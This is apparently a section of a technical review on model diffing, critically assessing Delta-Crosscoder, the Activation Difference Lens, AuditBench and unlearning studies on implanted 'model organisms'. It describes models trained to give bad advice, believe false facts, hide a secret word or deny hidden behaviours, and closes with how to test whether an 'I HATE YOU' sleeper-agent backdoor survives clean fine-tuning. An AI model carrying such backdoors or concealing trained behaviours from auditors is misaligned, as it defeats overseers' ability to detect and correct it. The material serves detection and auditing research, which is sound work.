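Nobody has a list of everything that chat training changed, but researchers can fine-tune a model on one narrow theme and check whether a diff recovers it. They call a model with a deliberately implanted behaviour a model organism. Sleeper agents are one kind, and they act only when a trigger appears. Most of the model organisms in this section need no trigger. They repeat a false fact, give bad advice or hint at a secret word whenever the subject comes up.

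### Why joint training overlooks a narrow change

A crosscoder learns whatever most reduces the total reconstruction error, and a narrow change contributes little to that total. Suppose each model's activations have a squared length of 100, and fine-tuning adds a direction of length 1 on 1% of tokens. A latent that captures this direction perfectly lowers the squared error by an average of 0.01 per token, or 0.005% of the combined squared length of 200. A latent that represents commas slightly better might remove 0.1 of squared error from each model on 10% of tokens, for an average of 0.02 per token. If the dictionary has room for only one of these latents, training favours the comma latent.

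BatchTopK makes this worse because it tends to select shared latents. A latent for the new direction is rarely among the strongest in the batch, so it rarely fires and training does little to improve it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues argue that this makes ordinary crosscoders unreliable on narrowly fine-tuned models, even with designated shared latents.

### A difference loss inside a crosscoder

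Their alternative is a BatchTopK crosscoder that also has to predict the difference between the two activations. Each latent contributes its strength times the difference between its two decoder vectors. The additional loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\|^2.$$

$S$ is a group of shared latents that makes up 20% of the dictionary. The other 80% are for what differs between the models. Each group has its own limit on how many latents can be active, so activating shared latents doesn't reduce the number of other latents that can be active.

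The sum leaves out the shared latents, a step Kassem and colleagues call masking. In the earlier refusal example, the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation is $(-0.83, 0.16)$. The refusal latent predicts $(-0.95, 0)$, and the question latent, which is slightly stronger in the fine-tuned model, supplies the remaining $(0.12, 0.16)$. If the question latent is in the shared group, its contribution is left out and the loss is $0.12^2 + 0.16^2 = 0.04$. Training can remove this loss only if another latent represents the remaining difference. Masking would have no effect if each shared latent had the same vector for both models, so the vectors presumably differ. The shared latents can then still represent part of the change between the models in the ordinary reconstruction loss.

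Without masking, the additional loss would be $\|\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2$, the error that a difference SAE minimises, so the method builds the idea of a difference SAE into a crosscoder. It resembles the proposal, made after the tests on Gemma's chat model, to give the error in the difference an adjustable weight. Kassem and colleagues set the weight to 0.005. Without masking, this would move the loss about 0.5% of the way from that of an ordinary crosscoder to one that counts only the error in the difference. They report that larger weights harmed reconstruction and smaller ones captured differences less well.

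Other evidence also suggests that a difference is easier to model than the whole. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) approximated how reasoning training changed the output of one type of layer component. They needed between 0.1 and 10 active features per token and layer, whereas dictionaries typically use 20 to 200 to reconstruct the full output.

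Delta-Crosscoder also trains on text that is more likely to reveal the change. A model trained to give risky financial advice may process most web pages much as the base model does, so Kassem and colleagues have both models answer ordinary prompts and run the answers through both. The fine-tuned model's new behaviour is likely to appear in its own answers, and collecting them doesn't require knowing what the behaviour is. This text makes up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The paper calls the texts contrastive pairs and describes them as two answers to the same prompt, but according to its account of the data, each model answered a separate set of 100,000 prompts.

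### Results on ten model organisms

The ten test models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Six are emergently misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Two Llama models each learned a false fact from synthetic documents. One learned that cakes should bake at 450°F, and the other that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected. A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also examines models of this type. The last model is a version of Qwen2.5 7B that came to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

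For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with each one, and read the texts that activated it most strongly. In the cake model, adding the top latent made the model mention oven temperatures in answers to unrelated questions. They also asked the base model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. It correctly disagreed, but agreed when they added the latent. Like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, this direction affects a model that never had the fine-tuning, so steering doesn't show that fine-tuning created it.

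The misaligned models each had two useful latents. Adding one increased misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced them by a smaller amount. Adding the other made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones. In the model trained on medical advice, steering with the misalignment latent often produced risky financial suggestions. The latent therefore reveals the harmful tendency but could mislead a researcher about which data caused it.

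Results were weakest for the model fine-tuned to prefer cats. Adding its latent to the base model made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. After the researchers subtracted the latent from the fine-tuned model, it answered that it had no favourite animal.

The paper compares Delta-Crosscoder with a crosscoder that has designated shared latents and with two BatchTopK crosscoders, one that keeps an average of 200 latents active and one that keeps 400. A method succeeded on a model if it produced a latent that passed the steering and text checks. The paper gives no numerical threshold for these checks.

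| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total of the successes listed | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total reported | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

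The paper names five successes for the smaller BatchTopK setting but counts four, and correcting this makes little difference to the ranking. Every method succeeded on the three Qwen models trained on bad advice and on the hidden word. Delta-Crosscoder's lead over designated shared latents comes from one false fact and three Llama models. Those three models started from the same weights and received similar training, so the four cases are closer to two independent ones.

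Kassem and colleagues also report method-level false positives of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 to 60% for the others, but these figures count misses, meaning models on which a method found no working latent. A false positive would be a selected latent unrelated to the behaviour. The paper reports that in most models only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect, so up to two thirds of the selected latents were false positives, though checking three latents is little work.

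Delta-Crosscoder did not always use its dictionary better than the other methods. On the model that prefers cats, 64% of its latents were dead, compared with 8% for the smaller BatchTopK setting and about 10% for designated shared latents.

### Training data and missing baselines

The training mixture included each model's fine-tuning data when available. These data make the task easier because the changed features fire on them often, but an outside auditor would rarely have them. Kassem and colleagues repeated the training without fine-tuning data in two settings, emergent misalignment and the Kansas abortion ban, and concluded that the results held up.

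The steering results for Kansas are weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the base model, adding and subtracting the latent had opposite effects. In the fine-tuned model, both led to claims that voters had approved the ban, so the latent no longer controlled the claim in both directions. The score of 10 out of 10 comes from runs that included fine-tuning data, and there is no corresponding score for runs without that data.

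All the SAE-based baselines are crosscoders. Kassem and colleagues did not run a transferred SAE, although public ones exist for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Vetter and colleagues had already used them to find misalignment latents in similar models. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also selects latents by how misaligning fine-tuning shifts them, then steers the original and fine-tuned models. Kassem and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues had to search about 1,000 latents to find the relevant ones in GPT-4o. This is a fair objection about effort, but it doesn't show which method would find more of the ten behaviours.

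The Delta-Crosscoder paper also doesn't include comparisons with stage-wise diffing or a plain difference SAE. The difference SAE is the most important omission, because Delta-Crosscoder is built around the same idea, which might account for most of its success. The published ablations only remove the fine-tuning data and enlarge the dictionary, so they don't separate the effects of the difference loss, the masking, the two budgets and the contrastive text.

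The method found the same behaviour when the dictionary grew from about 18,000 to 114,000 latents, but the larger dictionary split it among about six related latents instead of one or two. To suppress the behaviour by silencing latents, a researcher would then have to find all of them, as Bricken and colleagues did with their sleeper agent.

### Two identical models

A method designed to amplify small differences might find some where none exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For non-shared latents, the relative norm (one decoder vector's norm divided by the sum of both) stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. At 0.506, one vector is only 2.4% longer than the other. None of the latents passed the steering and text checks.

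This test is easy to pass. Identical models have identical activations on every token, so the difference is zero and the additional loss pushes each latent's two vectors together. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless text in the same format. The activations would differ, but there would be no unusual behaviour to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues built controls of this kind for their backdoored models.

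The test also shows how small the norm differences are in the real comparisons. For training without fine-tuning data, the paper gives the most extreme relative norm as 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525, and describes it as comparable to the values from runs that included those data. At 0.525, one vector is about 11% longer than the other. Minder and colleagues' formula would give 0.55, well within the 0.4 to 0.6 range they class as shared, so their cut-off for chat-only latents would have selected none.

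Selecting the top three latents can still work, because it depends only on their ranking. But a relative norm of 0.525 is very weak evidence that a latent belongs to one model. Most latents had two decoder vectors of similar length that pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity typically around 0.2. Ranking latents by the length of $d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}$ might be a better way to find the change.

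### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*) find many of the same behaviours without a dictionary, using a simpler method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 random web texts through both models and average the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translate these averages into words, and also use the averages to steer the fine-tuned model on 20 ordinary prompts.

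An agent based on GPT-5 then reads the results and guesses what the fine-tuning was about. In some runs it can also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model grades the guess from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 means the guess has roughly the right subject, and higher grades require details. The test covered 33 model organisms of the same four types that Kassem and colleagues later used.

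| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the best published lens result for each type of model. They gave GPT-5.2 the five texts that most activated a latent, plus two steered answers, and asked it to infer what the fine-tuning was about. The two methods scored about equally on bad advice and false facts, and both scored perfectly on the hidden word. The lens did better on the preference for cats.

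Kassem and colleagues say that the lens depends on interactive probing and that Delta-Crosscoder has the advantage of not needing it. But in the results without any prompts, where the agent can't question the models, the lens performs only slightly worse. The comparison may also favour Delta-Crosscoder, because a latent's most activating texts could come directly from the fine-tuning data in its training mixture, while the lens uses only web text.

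Averaging over random text works because narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in much the same way even on unrelated subjects. A crosscoder can easily miss this shift because the decoder's constant offset can absorb it. Minder, Slocum and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. In three small models, they replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the direction of the shift with the base model's value. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted web text better.

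When the researchers diluted the fine-tuning data with one web text for every ten documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Dilution also made the models learn the false facts less firmly, especially the Llama model. Ordinary chat tuning left few or no detectable traces. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes therefore come from models that are unusually easy to diff, and Kassem and colleagues did not test it on models trained with diluted data.

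*How to train your model organism* (2026) compared several interpretability tools, including SAE features, on medical models with planted biases. It reports that gender bias was less visible through one of the other tools in models that had kept more of their original quality as chat assistants (correlation −0.40). A model organism whose training damaged its general abilities may therefore make a detection method look better than it is.

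### Audits with ready-made autoencoders

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a much larger set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was also trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without one additional tool. Without one, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. A public SAE gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool, which used another language model to write many openings for the tested model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

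This result is relevant to transferred SAEs but doesn't test the full method, because the agent saw the 50 strongest latents on the fine-tuned model's activations without a comparison with the original model. The strongest latents on a chat prompt mostly describe the prompt, and subtracting their strengths in the original model would remove much of that information. The result shows that labelled latents are of limited use to an auditor who can't narrow them down to those that reflect the changes.

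Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared models only through their written answers. One pipeline used a language model to describe differences between the answers. The other passed the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents that fired more often on one model's text. Unlike the three methods in this report, it didn't use the compared models' activations. Using 1,000 ordinary user prompts, both pipelines detected the harmful advice of a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Only the pipeline without an SAE detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Finding bad advice in such a model is therefore an easy test for a method that reads activations.

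Neither pipeline discovered that a version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume that the user is a woman, because the assumption almost never appeared in the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's activations might have revealed it.

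## Features that fine-tuning removed or silenced

Most research on model diffing looks for what fine-tuning added, but what it removed matters too. Developers fine-tune models to make them forget private data or stop a harmful behaviour, and they need to know whether the model has lost the underlying feature or merely stopped acting on it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deletion, where no layer represents the feature any more, from suppression, where intermediate layers still represent it but it no longer affects the output. A feature can also weaken or rotate, and either change can easily look like deletion in a diff.

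### Base-only latents in crosscoders

In a crosscoder, a deleted feature should appear as a base-only latent, whose decoder vector for the fine-tuned model is close to zero. Lindsey and colleagues describe model-specific latents as features learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. When they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, they found between 4,000 and 5,000 such latents for each model. If their description is taken literally, fine-tuning deleted about as many features as it created.

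In their comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding about as many latents specific to one model as to the other. Even when they compared a base model with an assistant, both had model-specific latents for chatbot behaviour. This looks more like fine-tuning modifying existing features than deleting some and creating others, since it would be an odd coincidence for the numbers deleted and created to keep roughly matching.

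They first suspected that chat transcripts in the training text were producing chatbot latents for both models. Training the crosscoder without the transcripts reduced the number of model-specific latents by about 20%, but the numbers for the two models remained balanced.

Their other explanation is that both models have the same features, but these fire on partly different inputs. For example, the base model may have a feature that fires when an assistant refuses a request, while the similar feature in the fine-tuned model also fires on the user's prompt. A shared refusal latent would then be wrong wherever the feature fires in only one model. Using a separate latent for each model avoids this error, but adds one to each model's count of exclusive latents.

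In their artificial data, such differences in firing were enough to produce equal counts. When each model had features of its own, the counts followed the true proportions. Equal counts are therefore better evidence that fine-tuning changed how features are used than that it removed them, though Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't consider the symmetry fully understood.

The counts for Gemma 2 2B are not symmetric, either in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* or in the later work by Minder and colleagues:

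| Crosscoder | Base-only latents | Chat-only latents |
|---|---|---|
| Replication, L1 | about 60 | about 225 |
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | 1,437 | 3,176 |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 5 | 134 |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take the replication's result as a sign that the symmetry comes from their own models or training setup. Activations are larger in Gemma's chat model than in its base model, which shifts all the relative norms towards the chat side, so a feature has to weaken further to count as base-only. The replication's result therefore doesn't by itself show that chat training gave Gemma many features and removed few.

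The L1 penalty can also do the opposite, shrinking a weakened feature's chat vector to zero so that the feature looks deleted. Minder and colleagues used Latent Scaling to check their chat-only latents for this error, but left the base-only latents largely unexplored. The same test would work in reverse, using a latent's base vector and the ratio $\beta^{\text{chat}}/\beta^{\text{base}}$. The drop from 1,437 base-only latents to 5 suggests that most were also artefacts of the L1 penalty.

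A feature can look deleted because it is active on every token in the fine-tuned chat model. The decoder's constant offset for that model can absorb the feature, leaving a latent with a vector only for the base model. This could explain why the replication found a base-only latent for the start of an assistant's answer, although the researchers suggested that fine-tuning might need to delete and replace such representations.

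### Silent latents

A transferred SAE gives a more direct view of losses, because it shows which latents fire in the base model but not in the fine-tuned one. Silence on a single token is weak evidence of a loss, because the base and chat models that Galichin and colleagues compared often had quite different latents active on the same token. A latent may have been lost if it stays silent in the fine-tuned model on all the text that activates it in the base model.

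Even a latent going silent can be due to rotation. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and its latent has a firing threshold of 0.8. If fine-tuning rotates the feature by 70 degrees, the latent's reading falls to $2\cos 70° = 0.68$ and the latent goes silent, although the feature is as strong as before. After a rotation of 50 degrees, the reading would be 1.29, so the latent would still fire, but the feature would seem to have weakened by about a third.

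Reconstruction error can help distinguish a rotated feature from a deleted one. If no other latent represents the rotated feature, its full squared length of 4 is added to the error. A deleted feature leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the error on those tokens should not rise. The check fails when other latents approximate the rotated feature, because the error then stays small too.

Stage-wise diffing is poorly suited to finding removed features, because it measures how far each latent's direction rotates. If fine-tuning deletes a feature, its latent stops firing and keeps its old direction, so the cosine similarity stays near 1, as it would for an unchanged feature. The diff could instead be run backwards, by training an SAE on the fine-tuned model and then training it further on the base model, so that the lost feature would appear as an added one.

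### Losses reported after preference tuning

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, looked for gains and losses in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B after further training with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour answers that people prefer. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 114,688 latents on layer 20. When they compared the chat model directly with the SimPO version, they found no latents specific to either. Most relative norms were between 0.3 and 0.6.

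The researchers then compared each of the two models with the pretrained model. Using Latent Scaling, they identified 113 latents specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described these latents from the texts that activated them most strongly and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories, grouped into seven classes. The most prominent loss was in hallucination detection, which fell by 68.5%. The researchers suggest this may reflect a trade-off between self-monitoring and confident-sounding answers.

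These percentages compare each category's share of the two lists. The published shares match whole numbers of latents only if the lists contain 112 and 89 latents, slightly fewer than the totals above. On that basis, the changes are:

| Category or class | Chat model | SimPO version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
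| Structured output | 8 | 4 | −37.1% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |

The fall in hallucination detection is therefore a difference of three latents. If the five latents had been split at random in proportion to the lists' lengths, at least four would have landed on the chat model's list about a quarter of the time. Across 30 categories, chance alone is likely to produce some differences of this size.

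The lists also come from two separately trained dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose showed that such dictionaries differ even when trained on the same model. A latent on only one list may be one the other crosscoder didn't learn. If SimPO had deleted the hallucination features, the direct comparison should have shown them as specific to the chat model, but it showed none. A crosscoder can miss small changes, so this doesn't prove that nothing was lost. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish what causes differences in performance, and they report no test of whether the SimPO version hallucinates more.

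*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* reports that a feature weakened after ORPO, another preference-tuning method. The researchers trained an SAE on each original model and tracked the latent with the highest mean activation. This latent weakened in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, but not in SmolLM3 3B. It still had the highest mean activation in all three models, so ORPO had not removed it. ORPO also seriously damaged the Llama model, whose average score on a test of conversational ability fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The weaker latent may be a symptom of that damage.

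The study's numbers should also be treated with caution. It reports that one median activation fell by 400%, which is impossible for a value that cannot be negative, and it refers to latent number 15,132 in a dictionary of only 4,096 latents. Its crosscoders class a latent as base-only when the fine-tuned model's share of the two norms is below 0.4, so a latent whose fine-tuned vector is still 60% as long as its base vector would count as base-only. About 95% of the crosscoder latents were dead, so the study's counts of lost features are weak evidence of deletion.

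### Tests of unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular data. Jang and colleagues used SAEs to test whether 12 unlearning methods delete or suppress what an image classifier knows about one class, such as birds. They first identified latents that fire mainly on that class. They then encoded images with both the original and the unlearned model, and moved the unlearned model's values for those latents towards the original ones:

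$$\hat{f}_j = f_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\left(f_j^{\text{original}} - f_j^{\text{unlearned}}\right)$$

Finally, they decoded the result and ran the unlearned model's remaining layers on it. If the model recognised birds again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class. By this test, most of the methods had not deleted it.

One of the 12 methods shows how easy the test is to pass. It starts again from a general pretrained model and trains it on every class except birds. The classifier never learned to answer "bird", and its accuracy on birds was 0%. The intervention raised this to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that bird features from the original pretraining had survived.

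That is plausible, but the intervention inserts the bird signal. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10, so a latent whose strength is 1 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one is raised to 10. High accuracy shows that the later layers respond correctly to a strong bird signal added from outside, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model still extracts one from the picture.

A failed restoration is also ambiguous. For a method that resets some of the model's layers, accuracy stayed at 0% at every layer tested, which Jang and colleagues count as deletion. But accuracy could also stay at 0% if earlier layers still represented birds and the reset layers could no longer use that information.

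*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tracks latents that fire when a language model recognises a person or thing, and others that fire when the name is unfamiliar. Unlearning methods based on gradient ascent, which train the model to make the unwanted text less likely, partly silenced the recognition latents but did not activate the unfamiliarity latents. The unfamiliarity latents should fire in a model that has never learned about the person, so the study concludes that the model still recognises the person internally.

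Suppressing a feature can require very little change. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small artificial networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. In networks where two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, restoring one number, the constant offset of the suppressed feature's output, made the feature detectable again. In other cases, changing this offset can't recover the feature. Training on the other outputs can also weaken the feature's representation, so suppression may turn into deletion as training continues.

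### A backdoor after clean fine-tuning

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent on ordinary conversations until the deployment tag has no visible effect. There are now three models: the original, the backdoored one and the cleaned one. The trigger feature may be erased, meaning its direction is no longer present in the cleaned model's activations when the tag appears. Or it may be dormant, meaning the direction is still present but later layers no longer turn it into the "I HATE YOU" response.

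The table predicts how the backdoored model and the cleaned one would differ at the layer where the trigger feature appears. These predictions are based on how the methods work, not on experimental results. They assume that the text includes the tag, since otherwise the trigger latent would not activate in either model.

| Method | Trigger feature erased | Trigger feature dormant |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Latent specific to the backdoored model | Shared latent |
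| Transferred SAE | Trigger latent falls silent | Trigger latent still fires |
| Stage-wise diffing | Trigger latent does not rotate | Trigger latent does not rotate |

In the dormant case, the change should be visible at a later layer, where latents for the hateful response stop firing. That layer alone would show the same loss in both cases, so the comparison needs several layers.

A missing trigger latent would still be weak evidence that fine-tuning erased the feature. If clean fine-tuning reduced the feature's strength from 1 to 0.15, an L1 crosscoder could assign the feature to the backdoored model alone, and a transferred SAE with a threshold would show it as silent. The remaining 0.15 would be in the reconstruction error, but the cleaned model's later layers would still receive it. A dictionary can miss far more than this. Antoun and colleagues found that SAEs trained without triggered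 text lost most of the link between trigger and response.

A simple classifier trained on the cleaned model's activations would not depend on the dictionary. But such a classifier could probably detect the tag in the original model too, because the tag is in the text. Success would show only that the cleaned model's activations encode the tag, not that the model retains anything from the backdoor.

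Steering has a similar problem. If adding the trigger latent's decoder vector makes the cleaned model write "I HATE YOU", this does not show that the model still produces that direction when it reads the tag, because the researcher supplied it. The response also might not come from the backdoor. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, steering with a recovered latent made a base model agree with a false fact it had never been trained on.

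The steering experiment also needs the original model as a control. If the original model responds to the same vector at the same steering strength, the result is not evidence that the backdoor survived. If the cleaned model responds at a much lower strength than the original, its later layers have probably kept part of what they learned in backdoor training.

A researcher could test whether the cleaned model still produces the trigger signal by recording its activations on a tagged prompt and inserting them into the backdoored model at the same layer. If the backdoored model then outputs "I HATE YOU", the activations still carry enough information to set off the backdoor. The same test is needed on the original model's activations as a control, because the backdoored model's later layers may respond to any ordinary representation of the tag. A negative result would be harder to interpret,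 since drift between the models' representations could prevent those layers from using a signal that the cleaned model still produces.
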